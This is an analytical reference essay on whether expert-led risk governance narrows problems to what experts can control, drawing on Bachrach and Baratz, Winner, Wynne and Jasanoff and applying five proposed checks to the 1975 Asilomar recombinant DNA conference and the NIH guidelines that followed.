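# How expert-led risk governance narrows problems to what experts can fix: from recombinant DNA to AI safety frameworks

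## What the criticism claims and how to test it

Expert-led risk governance is the practice of letting the people who know a technology best, often its developers, decide which of its dangers need rules and what the rules should be. The standard example is recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. When biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, they asked whether a bacterium carrying the new DNA could escape from the laboratory and make people ill. Biologists can study that risk and reduce it by using sealed rooms or strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a flask. But experiments can't settle who should own the bacterium or whether anyone should make it at all, and containment doesn't address either question.

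The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA research that dealt with the escape of modified organisms from the lab. Critics of that choice have argued ever since that experts who regulate their own technology define its risks as the ones they know how to contain and leave the rest off the agenda. People have made the same criticism of nanotechnology, geoengineering and gene editing, and now make it of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies tie specified dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards.

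The criticism combines three ideas: framing, self-regulation and narrowing. Framing means choosing what counts as the problem before anyone assesses how large it is. Someone who asks how likely the bacterium is to escape is framing it as a possible infection, while a patent lawyer would frame it as property. Self-regulation means that a technology's developers write the rules for it, whether or not a government later adopts them. Narrowing means reducing the concerns a technology raises to those its experts can measure and control. Self-regulation and narrowing can occur separately, because developers can write rules for themselves that cover ownership and purpose, and a government agency with no stake in a technology can narrow the concerns as much as any industry. Narrowing isn't necessarily bad, since a fire inspector who ignores a building's beauty is doing the job properly.

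### Keeping an issue off the agenda

The theory behind the criticism began in studies of who ran American towns. Researchers had mostly studied power by finding contested votes and recording who won. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that this method misses every dispute that never reaches a vote. They used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, myths and political procedures.

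Bachrach and Baratz give the example of school administrators in a small town known as Springdale, studied by the sociologists Vidich and Bensman. The administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled all its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. They kept quiet without anyone having defeated them. Bachrach and Baratz add that the town's leaders may have maintained this situation without meaning to, so the idea can also apply to scientific meetings, where a conspiracy is rarely plausible.

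An obvious objection is that nobody can observe a nondecision, since it did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz answer that an observer can still find the underlying grievance, and the rules and habits that favour some issues over others. Anyone who claims that experts kept a concern off an agenda therefore has to show that the concern existed, preferably by naming who held it and when. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raises the harder objection that the concept combines covert control, where somebody works to suppress an issue, with the general bias of a system, where perhaps nobody does. This difference is a large part of the dispute between critics, who say that scientists chose a narrow agenda, and defenders, who say that scientists inherited one.

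In a less famous part of the 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power from authority, which is useful for studying experts. A has power over B when the two disagree and B gives way for fear of a sanction. A has authority over B when B complies because the demand seems reasonable by B's own values and because A could give reasons for it if asked. Most deference to scientists is authority in this sense. The authority is "false" when B believes such reasons exist and they don't. A public may therefore let biologists set the agenda without having been overpowered, so the test is whether the biologists could give good reasons for what they left out.

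### The word "risk" and the numbers behind it

Agendas also depend on vocabulary. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Langdon Winner argues that people give something up when they agree to talk about "risk" instead of "hazard" or "danger". If there is a deep pit beside the path children take to school, the town fills it or fences it. Once people call the pit a risk, they start to ask how likely a fall is, how bad it would be, and how the cost of a fence compares with the town's other needs. People take risks in the hope of gain, so whoever calls something a risk tacitly accepts that it brings some benefit and that the people exposed to it share in that benefit.

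Uncertainty then becomes a reason to wait. Winner's example is a study of chromosome damage among residents near Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The researcher found signs that the residents faced higher risks of cancer, miscarriage and birth defects, but urged prudence in reading the results because he had no contemporary control population. Winner remarks that the scientists had to be scrupulous even though whoever dumped the chemicals may have been reckless.

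Winner grants that "risk" was the accurate word for laboratory mishaps with recombinant DNA, and he does not accuse risk analysts of bad faith. He feared that the early talk of risk would keep shaping debate about genetic engineering for decades, even after the issue had moved from lethal bugs escaping a laboratory to human beings taking control of their own evolution. He feared it would even lead to a rule giving quick approval to any development without a substantial, quantifiable risk. This prediction can be checked against later history. His argument about the word itself, though, rests on ordinary usage, and he does not measure whether debates about "hazards" end differently from debates about "risks".

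The sociologist Brian Wynne (1984), in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, went inside the calculations. The conventional formula is

R = P × C

where P is the probability of an event and C is the harm it would do, in deaths for example. Suppose that one plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people, and that another plant kills one person every year without fail. Both score one death per year. Wynne's objection is that these may be radically different events to live with, and the formula drops the difference.

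How dangerous a plant appears also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose plant A causes two deaths a year and makes four tonnes of product, while plant B causes one death and makes one tonne. A is twice as dangerous as B per year but half as dangerous per tonne. As Wynne observes, a worker may want the risk per hour of work, a manager the risk per unit of output, and a neighbour the risk per year of living there. People cannot settle which measure to use by calculation alone. Analysts must also decide which accidents to count. The Rasmussen study of American reactor safety grouped the possible releases into 14 categories, and there is no guarantee that an analysis of this kind has found every significant release.

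Some assumptions in expert estimates of danger are about how people behave. For example, Times Higher Education's *Patronising Joe Public* mentions British officials who asserted, despite contrary evidence, that slaughterhouses would follow the rules.

The broadest omissions were in nuclear power. According to Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, the institutions in charge defined its risk as human deaths from the radiation that plants routinely discharge. They left out non-fatal illness, uranium mining, very long-lived waste, plutonium and weapons, civil liberties, and how many more plants might follow the one under discussion. When people objected, experts concluded that the public had exaggerated the risk. Wynne finds the same pattern in Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops. The question of whether to have such farming at all,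 and on what conditions, was replaced by the question of whether it was safe. Experts blamed opposition on ignorance, encouraged by surveys in which more than 30 per cent of the public appeared to believe that only modified tomatoes contain genes.

Disputes about risk are sometimes largely about something else. Wynne's *Public Perceptions of Risk* (1983) examines the transport of irradiated nuclear fuel through British residential areas. In 1980 the council in Ipswich tried to ban the shipments by bye-law, and the government refused to give the bye-law legal force. Specialists put much effort into calculating the dangers of transport, but part of the dispute was about whether a town may refuse the shipments. Wynne admits that he did not know whether the wider public opposed the shipments themselves. More critics should be this careful, because it is as easy to attribute a concern to the public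 without evidence as it is to ignore one.

These cases are limited evidence about self-regulation, because most involve state agencies and official advisers, often defending programmes that the state had backed. They support the idea that experts frame problems in ways that leave things out, but they don't show that experts do this more when they write their own rules.

### Jasanoff's four questions

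Sheila Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (2003) turned the criticism into a programme. She calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and other predictive methods "technologies of hubris". Analysts who use them focus more on well-defined, short-term dangers than on vague, long-term ones, and people who cannot state an objection in the analysts' terms struggle to be heard. Analysts also tend to learn only the lessons that fit their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for instance, kept refining tests of single chemicals while people were exposed to many at once. In 1984 a US-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a gas that killed thousands. The industry then improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but nobody developed a way to assess what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

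Her "technologies of humility" are methods, or institutional habits, for dealing with what cannot be predicted. They focus on four points: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?). For the recombinant bacterium, that means asking what it is for, which workers or neighbours are least able to protect themselves, who earns money from it, and how anyone would find out that the safety rules were failing. Containment, the physical or biological barriers that keep a hazardous organism inside the laboratory, is a good answer to the worry about who gets hurt, but it doesn't address what the bacterium is for or who profits from it.

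Jasanoff says the force of her four concepts is untested, and she wants them to complement prediction rather than replace it. She also says that people can frame a problem too broadly as well as too narrowly.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics often make three claims together: that an agenda was narrow, that it was narrow because the experts chose what they could control, and that the narrowness did harm. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

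To show that an agenda was narrow, a critic has to compare it with the concerns people had voiced by the time of the meeting, because every agenda is narrow compared with everything one might worry about.

It is much harder to show why experts dropped a subject. They may have had no tool for it, but they may also have had only three days to work, been limited by a sponsor's terms of reference, sincerely believed that infection was the urgent danger, or expected a legislature to handle the rest. The finished document could look the same in all these cases. A close match between the risks listed and the controls already available suggests that experts chose risks they could control, but people who work on a danger for years develop controls for it, so some match is likely anyway. Letters, minutes and early drafts are better evidence, especially if they record that someone proposed a topic and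 someone else rejected it and gave a reason.

Showing that a narrow agenda did harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a broader one. A broader meeting might have produced better rules, or none. Historians can partly make this comparison by tracing what became of an excluded concern, or by studying a country that set a wider agenda. Some excluded concerns will turn out to have been groundless, and leaving those out did little harm beyond losing the goodwill of the people who held them. Wynne would not consider that loss small, because he thinks much public distrust of scientific institutions comes from their habit of dismissing what people care about.

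### The case for a narrow agenda

The best general defence of narrowing the problem is division of labour. A meeting has a few days and a limited range of skills. If the participants take on the escape of organisms, ownership, military use and the morality of altering life, they may settle none of them while the research continues without rules. Experts also lack authority over values, so on this view scientists show restraint when they decline to rule on ownership. A microbiologist knows more than a bishop or a trade unionist about whether a strain of bacteria can survive in the human gut, but has no special knowledge of who should profit from it.

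The critics themselves offer some support for narrow, expert-led governance. Jasanoff lists problems with wide participation: people may lack the specialist knowledge or the money to take part, they may arrive too late to change anything, and research has consistently found that openness can inflame a controversy. Winner recalls Upton Sinclair, the socialist novelist whose *The Jungle* (1906) exposed unhealthy conditions in the Chicago stockyards. The scandal over that particular hazard brought new laws, and none of his later, broader attacks on capitalism did as much. Wynne wanted to expose how fragile the authority of formal risk assessment is, but he did not want analysts to stop doing it.

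In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans ask how far participation in technical decisions should extend. Their theory sometimes calls for more public involvement and sometimes for less. One of the cases they re-examine is Wynne's own study of how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, responded to scientific advice after the Chernobyl accident.

The defence works only if somebody else takes up the questions that scientists leave out. If scientists leave ownership to the legislature, and the legislature takes the scientists' agenda for the whole problem, nobody deals with ownership. Jasanoff gives reasons to doubt that others will step in. European policymakers briefly debated a "fourth hurdle", a review of the socio-economic effects of biotechnology, and then abandoned it. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably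 had the duty to study such effects. When no official body handles a question, activists sometimes raise it through protest. In the late 1990s a small activist organisation, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, forced Monsanto to back away from "Terminator" seeds, which would have stopped farmers from replanting part of their own harvest. Wynne, writing about hazardous waste policy, cautions that sceptics can more easily find flaws in a policy when governments split the management of a risk among many bodies.

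Deciding that escape needs attention today and that ownership can wait is itself a value judgement. The experts may be making it well, but they cannot claim to be leaving questions of value aside out of modesty.

### The five checks

The five checks test whether narrowing took place and what resulted from it. They are original to this reference, although the check on prior concerns follows from what Bachrach and Baratz say about latent issues. Each check has a possible result that would count against the criticism.

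1. Prior concerns: what had people said about the technology before the experts set their agenda, and who said it? The criticism loses force if nobody had raised the missing subject, or if critics raised it only years afterwards.

2. Agenda-setters: who picked the topics and the participants, and what did they stand to gain or lose? It counts against the criticism if people with no stake in the technology picked the topics, or if they had a real share in the choice and wanted the same ones.

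3. Exclusions and reasons: what did the organisers leave off, and did they say why? A sound reason that they gave at the time, such as another body's responsibility for the subject, counts against the criticism. One that participants first offer decades later should carry less weight.

4. Fit between risk categories and available controls: do the listed risks match what the experts could already measure or contain? A good fit is only weak evidence for the criticism, since one would expect some fit in any case. A bad fit is strong evidence against it, for example if the experts listed dangers for which they had no remedy, or told colleagues to stop work that nobody could make safe.

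5. The fate of what the experts excluded: did anyone else take up the missing questions, how soon, and with what power to act? The criticism fails on the point of harm if a competent body dealt with them in time to make a difference, or if the feared consequences never came. It gains if lawmakers copied the experts' definition of the problem and nobody with power to act went back to the rest.

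## 1971 to 1975: how recombinant DNA became a containment problem

Bacteria keep some of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids, which copy themselves as the cell grows and can move from one bacterium to another. In 1972 biologists learned how easy it was to splice foreign genes into such a loop. An enzyme called EcoRI, from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, cuts DNA at a particular short sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and her colleague Ronald Davis showed that any two pieces of DNA with these ends will join, whichever species they come from. If the spliced loop goes into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants inherit it. Biologists call this cloning a gene, and by October 1973 a group in California had done it with DNA from a frog.

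Researchers usually copied the DNA in K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Most biologists thought K-12 could no longer survive in the human gut, but its wild relatives live there. Much of the later safety debate concerned whether K-12 might survive there after all, or pass its new genes to a relative that could.

### Worries about use and worries about infection

The earliest public warnings were about what people would do with the technique. In November 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single gene from a bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how they used the occasion to warn the public about the manipulation of human genes. Beckwith feared that eugenic uses would deepen social and racial inequality. He belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who also objected to the exploitation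 of living things for profit and war. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the biologist Ethan Signer taught students about possible therapeutic, eugenic and military uses, and later called for a public discussion of "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". Beckwith returned to the subject in May 1971 in *The Social Impact of Modern Biology*, which opens with the fears about genetic engineering and test-tube babies that had prompted a British society of socially concerned scientists to act.

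Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who would run the Asilomar conference, knew about these concerns. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) records that in 1970 he had dinner with the bioethicist Leon Kass at the home of Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Kass published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology in 1971, and he and Berg exchanged letters about their dinner conversation. According to Yi, Berg was starting to think about the ethics of genetic engineering and reproductive cloning.

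Berg and his student Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, who taught the course, rang Berg, worried about infection, and objected that *E. coli* lives in people's intestines. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists, and by early 1972 he had shelved the experiment.

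Mertz gave up the experiment partly because she accepted Pollack's point about cancer, which she had not seriously considered before. But she also remembered the Shapiro and Beckwith controversy and felt, as she said in 1977, that "we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering". She thought society should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. Although ethical concerns helped stop the experiment that set off the affair, the conferences that followed dealt mainly with the danger of infection.

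Scientists had reason to fear that danger. SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and researchers later found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated. In 1971 Berg sought advice from virologists at the NIH, in a building dedicated to scientists who had died of infections they caught at work. In January 1973 he and others held a meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale told the participants that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of controlling cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. The participants found no evidence that any known virus had caused a human cancer, but they still drew up safety precautions. According to Yi, they also explored the social and ethical implications of using viruses for genetic engineering.

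Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had already tried self-regulation on a small scale. He had made hybrids of SV40 and a human respiratory virus and didn't want to share them with laboratories that might be careless. He persuaded the NIH to send samples only to researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke the agreement.

### From half an hour on a Friday to a moratorium

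In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to splice two plasmids and grow the result in *E. coli*. Somebody remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the meeting's chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and the chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning.

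Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that participants wanted to discuss the social implications as well as the hazards, and Yi likewise mentions younger scientists who raised broad social questions. But the letter that Singer and Söll then drafted to the National Academy of Sciences was about hazards. They warned of hybrid plasmids and viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" that might harm laboratory workers or the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee. The social questions could have dropped out without anyone deciding to suppress them, because the discussion lasted half an hour, the letter was addressed to a scientific academy, and more than a hundred biologists had to be willing to sign it.

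The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, and he chose the other members, all scientists. They met for a day at MIT in April 1974. Some members disliked telling colleagues what to study, but the group agreed on a letter, published in July as "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". It asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also urged caution with experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, called on the NIH to form an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting of "involved scientists" for early 1975.

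The moratorium was a real sacrifice. Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it. They are hardly neutral, but Dworkin, a lawyer who later criticised the conference, also credits the organisers with halting their own work. A company that sold the cutting enzymes even included a notice with its shipments saying that it supplied them on the understanding that buyers would not do the deferred experiments. The moratorium letter also set the meeting's topic, since anyone who accepted an invitation was coming to discuss biohazards.

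### Who came and what they could discuss

Berg and a small organising committee planned nearly the whole conference programme at one meeting in September 1974. Berg took suggestions for participants but decided the final list himself. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain that they invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts on its hazards. They say they limited attendance to allow frank discussion of the science and a searching analysis of the risks. About 150 people came, nearly all of them scientists, plus 16 journalists and four lawyers.

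The critics did not attend, and accounts differ on why. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, says that the organisers invited their opponents, who chose to boycott the meeting. According to Peterson, the organisers invited Beckwith, who could not come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from Science for the People in his place. They declined because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. Berg and David Baltimore, an MIT biologist on the committee, believed that they had also invited Jonathan King, another MIT biologist who spoke out on social issues, but King said that they had not. Matthew Meselson, who knew both bacterial genetics and biological warfare, was also absent. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls his absence surprising and notes that the selection of delegates remains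 unstudied. This looks more like a preference for eminent colleagues than a plan to keep critics out, though selecting for seniority would tend to exclude members of a young movement even without such a plan.

Baltimore opened the conference on Monday 24 February 1975 and set its limits. According to Peterson, who draws on the historian Charles Weiner, Baltimore reminded the audience that they were there to discuss the hazards of the research. The agenda did not include whether the research should be done at all or how to keep it from being used for biological warfare. Weiner, in a passage reproduced by the campaign website GMWatch (2025), adds human genetic intervention to the excluded subjects and says that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". Baltimore also told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

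Policy was on the timetable. A lawyer spoke after lunch on Monday, and three more spoke on Wednesday evening. The National Academy of Sciences' printed programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), includes a "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned" in its entry for that evening. Dworkin, one of the speakers, remembered that when people in the audience raised policy questions before then, the chairs ignored them or ruled them out of order and told them to wait for Wednesday.

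The organisers gave their reasons at different times. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that the agenda was chosen deliberately, because there was too little time, the applications to plants, animals and people were speculative and distant, and public health was the urgent matter. In May 1975, Baltimore (1975) wrote to an American official that the conference had not discussed weapons because the organisers were more concerned about the public health consequences of current research.

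The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) gives a different explanation. In its account, the organisers feared that talk of biowarfare would cause alarm, so they avoided the subject on the pretext that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. This is hard to reconcile with Baltimore's letter, in which he asks whether the treaty applied to recombinant DNA at all. The organisers may have assumed in February that it did and begun to doubt it by May, but a letter from the time is better evidence than an account written fifty years later.

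### Matching the containment to the risk

Three working groups had prepared reports on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from higher organisms. The plasmid group sorted experiments into six classes of increasing danger and ruled out the sixth class for the time being. The virus group mostly relied on the National Cancer Institute's existing safety rules for tumour viruses. Lewis dissented, wanting experiments that recombined animal virus DNA to wait for safer carriers.

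Few people liked being regulated by specialists from another field. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause one, and they admitted they had too little. Berg later said the debate changed when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting stricter safety rules for riskier ones. Until then, the choice had seemed to be between allowing all the experiments and allowing none. Under the new proposal, biologists who thought most of the work was harmless could vote for the same document as those who feared some of it.

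The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) made containment the governing principle. It recommended that scientists build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement set four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

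| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, drinking or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests that it will not be much more harmful, behave very differently in nature or resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
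| Moderate | The work may well produce an organism with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure lower than outside, and a host and carrier that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Disease or ecological disruption could be severe | Air locks, clothing changes, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and rigorously tested hosts and carriers that cannot grow outside the laboratory |

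The host and carrier requirements in the last two rows are forms of biological containment, which Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed at the conference. The host is a bacterium with growth needs so specific that it dies outside the laboratory. The carrier, or vector, is the plasmid or virus that takes the new DNA into the host, and it should grow only in that host. One group of scientists worked through the Tuesday night and had designed a safer viral carrier by morning.

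The logic is easier to see if one splits the chance of an accident into steps:

P(harm) = P(escape) × P(survival, given escape) × P(harm, given survival)

Air locks and safety cabinets reduce the first term, and a crippled host reduces the second. If a better room cuts escapes a hundredfold and a better host cuts survival a millionfold, the danger falls by a factor of a hundred million, provided that the two barriers fail independently. This holds even if nobody knows what a surviving organism would do, which is partly why containment was attractive in 1975, when the last term was almost pure guesswork. But a biologist still had to guess at that term to choose a containment level, and Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be intuitive at first.

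They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet at any containment level: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

### Cloning random pieces of primate DNA

Suppose a biologist in 1975 wants a library of monkey genes. She cuts up all the DNA from some monkey cells, splices the pieces at random into plasmids, and puts the plasmids into *E. coli*, planning to find out later which bacterium has which gene. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment.

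She applies the Summary Statement by first asking where the DNA comes from. DNA from warm-blooded animals is more likely than other DNA to contain the genes of viruses that could infect people, and Berg and colleagues are particularly concerned about primates. She cut the DNA at random, so she can't tell which of her bacteria, if any, received a dormant virus. She therefore needs a moderate-risk laboratory, and a host and carrier proven to grow poorly outside it. Berg and colleagues expected these only "in the near future", so in practice she has to wait for somebody to breed the bacterium.

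She must keep her library under those conditions until she has completely characterised the pieces. She can then grow any piece found to be harmless with ordinary carriers in the same laboratory, or with the safer ones in a low-risk laboratory. If she had started with frog DNA, low-risk containment and the safest available host would have been enough from the beginning. The experiment that Berg cancelled in 1971 would have required the same containment as the monkey library, because the rules for animal viruses allowed such work at moderate risk with a weakened host.

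The required containment therefore depends on the species, how pure and well understood the DNA is, whether it makes anything toxic, the volume of culture, and how weak the host is, but not on the experiment's purpose. Humans are primates, so human DNA would require the same containment as monkey DNA, whether or not the donor had agreed. A company that hoped to patent the bacteria would follow the same rules as a university that meant to give them away. The ban on pathogens and toxin genes would apply equally to a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory that wanted to work on the same organisms.

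Berg and colleagues based even their refusals on containment. They deferred the most dangerous experiments because existing hosts and facilities could not contain them, which implies that better hosts and facilities might. The scheme has no place for the objection that nobody should redesign human beings, which better containment would not answer.

### The open letter, the lawyers and the vote

On Wednesday morning the participants received *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* from Science for the People. Its signatories, who included Ausubel, Beckwith and King, were themselves biologists. Fredrickson quotes them as insisting that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation". They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the research wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public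 had more of a say. Scientific talks filled the morning, and the conference never formally discussed the letter.

The lawyers spoke that evening, for 20 minutes each. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband and a trustee of a bioethics institute, told the scientists that the risks and benefits of their work were social as well as scientific matters, and that the public, who paid for the work, would want a say. Alexander Capron complained that the conference had been as technical as any scientific meeting, which he called "counter-phobic behavior". Then Dworkin explained that the scientists could be liable if their work injured anyone, and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories.

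Liability frightened the scientists. Time's *Doomsday* calls the evening a calculated shock treatment, and several people who drafted the conference statement that night told Dworkin that it had greatly affected the result. He had advised the scientists to err toward regulating themselves too much if they wanted to avoid outside control. The one evening set aside for matters beyond biology thus gave them another reason to produce firm safety rules. Singer's and Capron's point about the public had much less effect.

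The participants received a statement of about 2,500 words at half past eight on Thursday and had to finish by noon. Brenner forced an early vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and a large majority agreed. After that, people proposed amendments faster than others could write them down, and when they asked for more discussion, the organisers reminded them of the time. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, said that the group was being "railroaded". The group never discussed one section of the draft, on how to monitor compliance, and the organisers dropped it from the published version. When Berg called for a final show of hands, only four or five people voted against the statement.

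The best-known dissenters thought the rules too strict. Watson had signed the moratorium letter in 1974, but on the Tuesday he called for ending the moratorium without the plasmid group's proposed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Lederberg worried that recommendations would harden into legislation. Cohen, according to Fredrickson, objected that he could not support wording he had not seen, though he is usually grouped with Watson and Lederberg as an opponent of restriction. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute also voted no, and was later concerned that there had been no ecologists with a global view. The few no votes therefore reflected dislike of regulation, dislike of the procedure, and perhaps a wish for a wider range of experts.

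This camp matters for the criticism because it shows the resistance the organisers faced. According to a film from the Science History Institute, some people outside the conference argued that there was no problem and that even talking about regulation would give others ideas. If Berg had put eugenics and patents on the agenda, he might have lost colleagues whose cooperation he needed because the rules would have no legal force. When many of the original leaders met again 25 years later, they agreed that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed it to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). This is the participants' own judgement and no one can test it, but the pressure from Watson and Lederberg makes it believable.

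### Factories, ignorance and weapons

The scientists also discussed problems they could not solve themselves. Near the start of the Summary Statement, Berg and colleagues warn that serious problems may arise when industry, medicine and agriculture use the technique on a large scale. They had no remedy beyond more research and a temporary limit on volume. They also say that little is known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, even less about whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms can infect animals or plants. Molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments that would settle such questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

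Someone protecting his own expertise would avoid these admissions. But they stay within the original framing. The Summary Statement treats industry as a place with larger vats, from which more organisms might escape, and does not mention who would own the vats.

Baltimore's letter went outside that framing. He wrote it on behalf of the committee's American members on 22 May 1975, two days after the Academy approved the Summary Statement. In it, he told Fred Iklé at the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that recombinant DNA could be used to create new agents of biological warfare. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force on 26 March, bans biological agents for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production". Baltimore asked whether the United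 States read this as covering recombinant DNA, and whether other signatories might read it differently.

Within three months, the organisers had taken a subject they had kept off the agenda to an official responsible for it. Defenders of a narrow agenda say experts should do this, but the letter is limited evidence for their view. It was private correspondence about the meaning of a treaty, and the published Summary Statement does not mention weapons, so a biologist who read only the statement would not have learned that the organisers were worried.

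### The five checks applied to Asilomar

The critics have good evidence of prior concerns. Biologists had argued about the eugenic, military and commercial uses of genetic engineering before Pollack's telephone call, and Berg had discussed the ethics with Kass in person. People outside biology were concerned too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg shortly before the conference, reminding him that scientists themselves had urged the public to discuss the moral, legal and political implications.

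Practising biologists chose both the topics and the guests, and they wanted to get back to work. Some had more at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Berg knew of the effort, although Yi reports that biochemists at Stanford had reservations about it. Dworkin, however, found it hard to believe that any of the organisers was better off than if he had kept quiet. They had stopped their own experiments and annoyed their colleagues. This evidence supports the criticism that biologists controlled the agenda, but it gives much less support to the charge that they acted out of self-interest.

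The reason for excluding weapons from the discussion dates from 1975 and is fair, since a treaty existed and the organisers followed it up. The fullest explanation for excluding human genetic engineering came twenty years later and so deserves less weight, though it is true that nobody could do it in 1975. Lack of time is the weakest reason, because the organisers had set the timetable themselves. Dworkin says that the idea of abandoning the research never surfaced. He also thought that asking whether to do it at all would have been pointless, because the technique already existed and scientists were excited about it.

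*Fit between risk categories and available controls.* Much of the scheme was standard laboratory practice, and the virus group borrowed its levels from the National Cancer Institute. But the scientists also demanded crippled bacteria that did not yet exist, and deferred experiments that no laboratory could make safe. This is strong evidence that they recognised biological dangers beyond those they could already control. It does not defend them against the criticism that they left out other kinds of concern, because the categories covered only biological danger.

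Among the excluded issues, weapons already had a treaty and an agency. In February 1975, no body with comparable authority existed to take up the ownership of modified organisms, the redesign of human beings or the public's role in the decision. By contrast, a new NIH advisory committee took up the safety rules within a day, adopting the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

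## 1976 to the 1990s: the excluded questions return

The NIH committee that adopted the Asilomar rules consisted mostly of biomedical researchers. Over the next sixteen months it turned the rules into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 (least secure) to P4 (most secure) and specified how weak the host bacteria had to be for each type of experiment. They covered only federally funded research, but scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Maxine Singer testified that some biologists had destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar rules because the new guidelines prohibited it (U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977).

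Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. He later pressed the NIH about companies, which did not depend on its grants. In a hearing excerpted in the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), he asked the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, whether it was ominous that companies might be working outside the guidelines. Fredrickson thought their precautions were probably just as strict but admitted he did not know.

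Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977. Singer wanted enforceable rules for privately funded work, but said the NIH was the wrong agency to enforce them because it also sponsored the research. Other biologists lobbied hard against legislation. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that September. Later bills were weaker, and Congress passed none of them.

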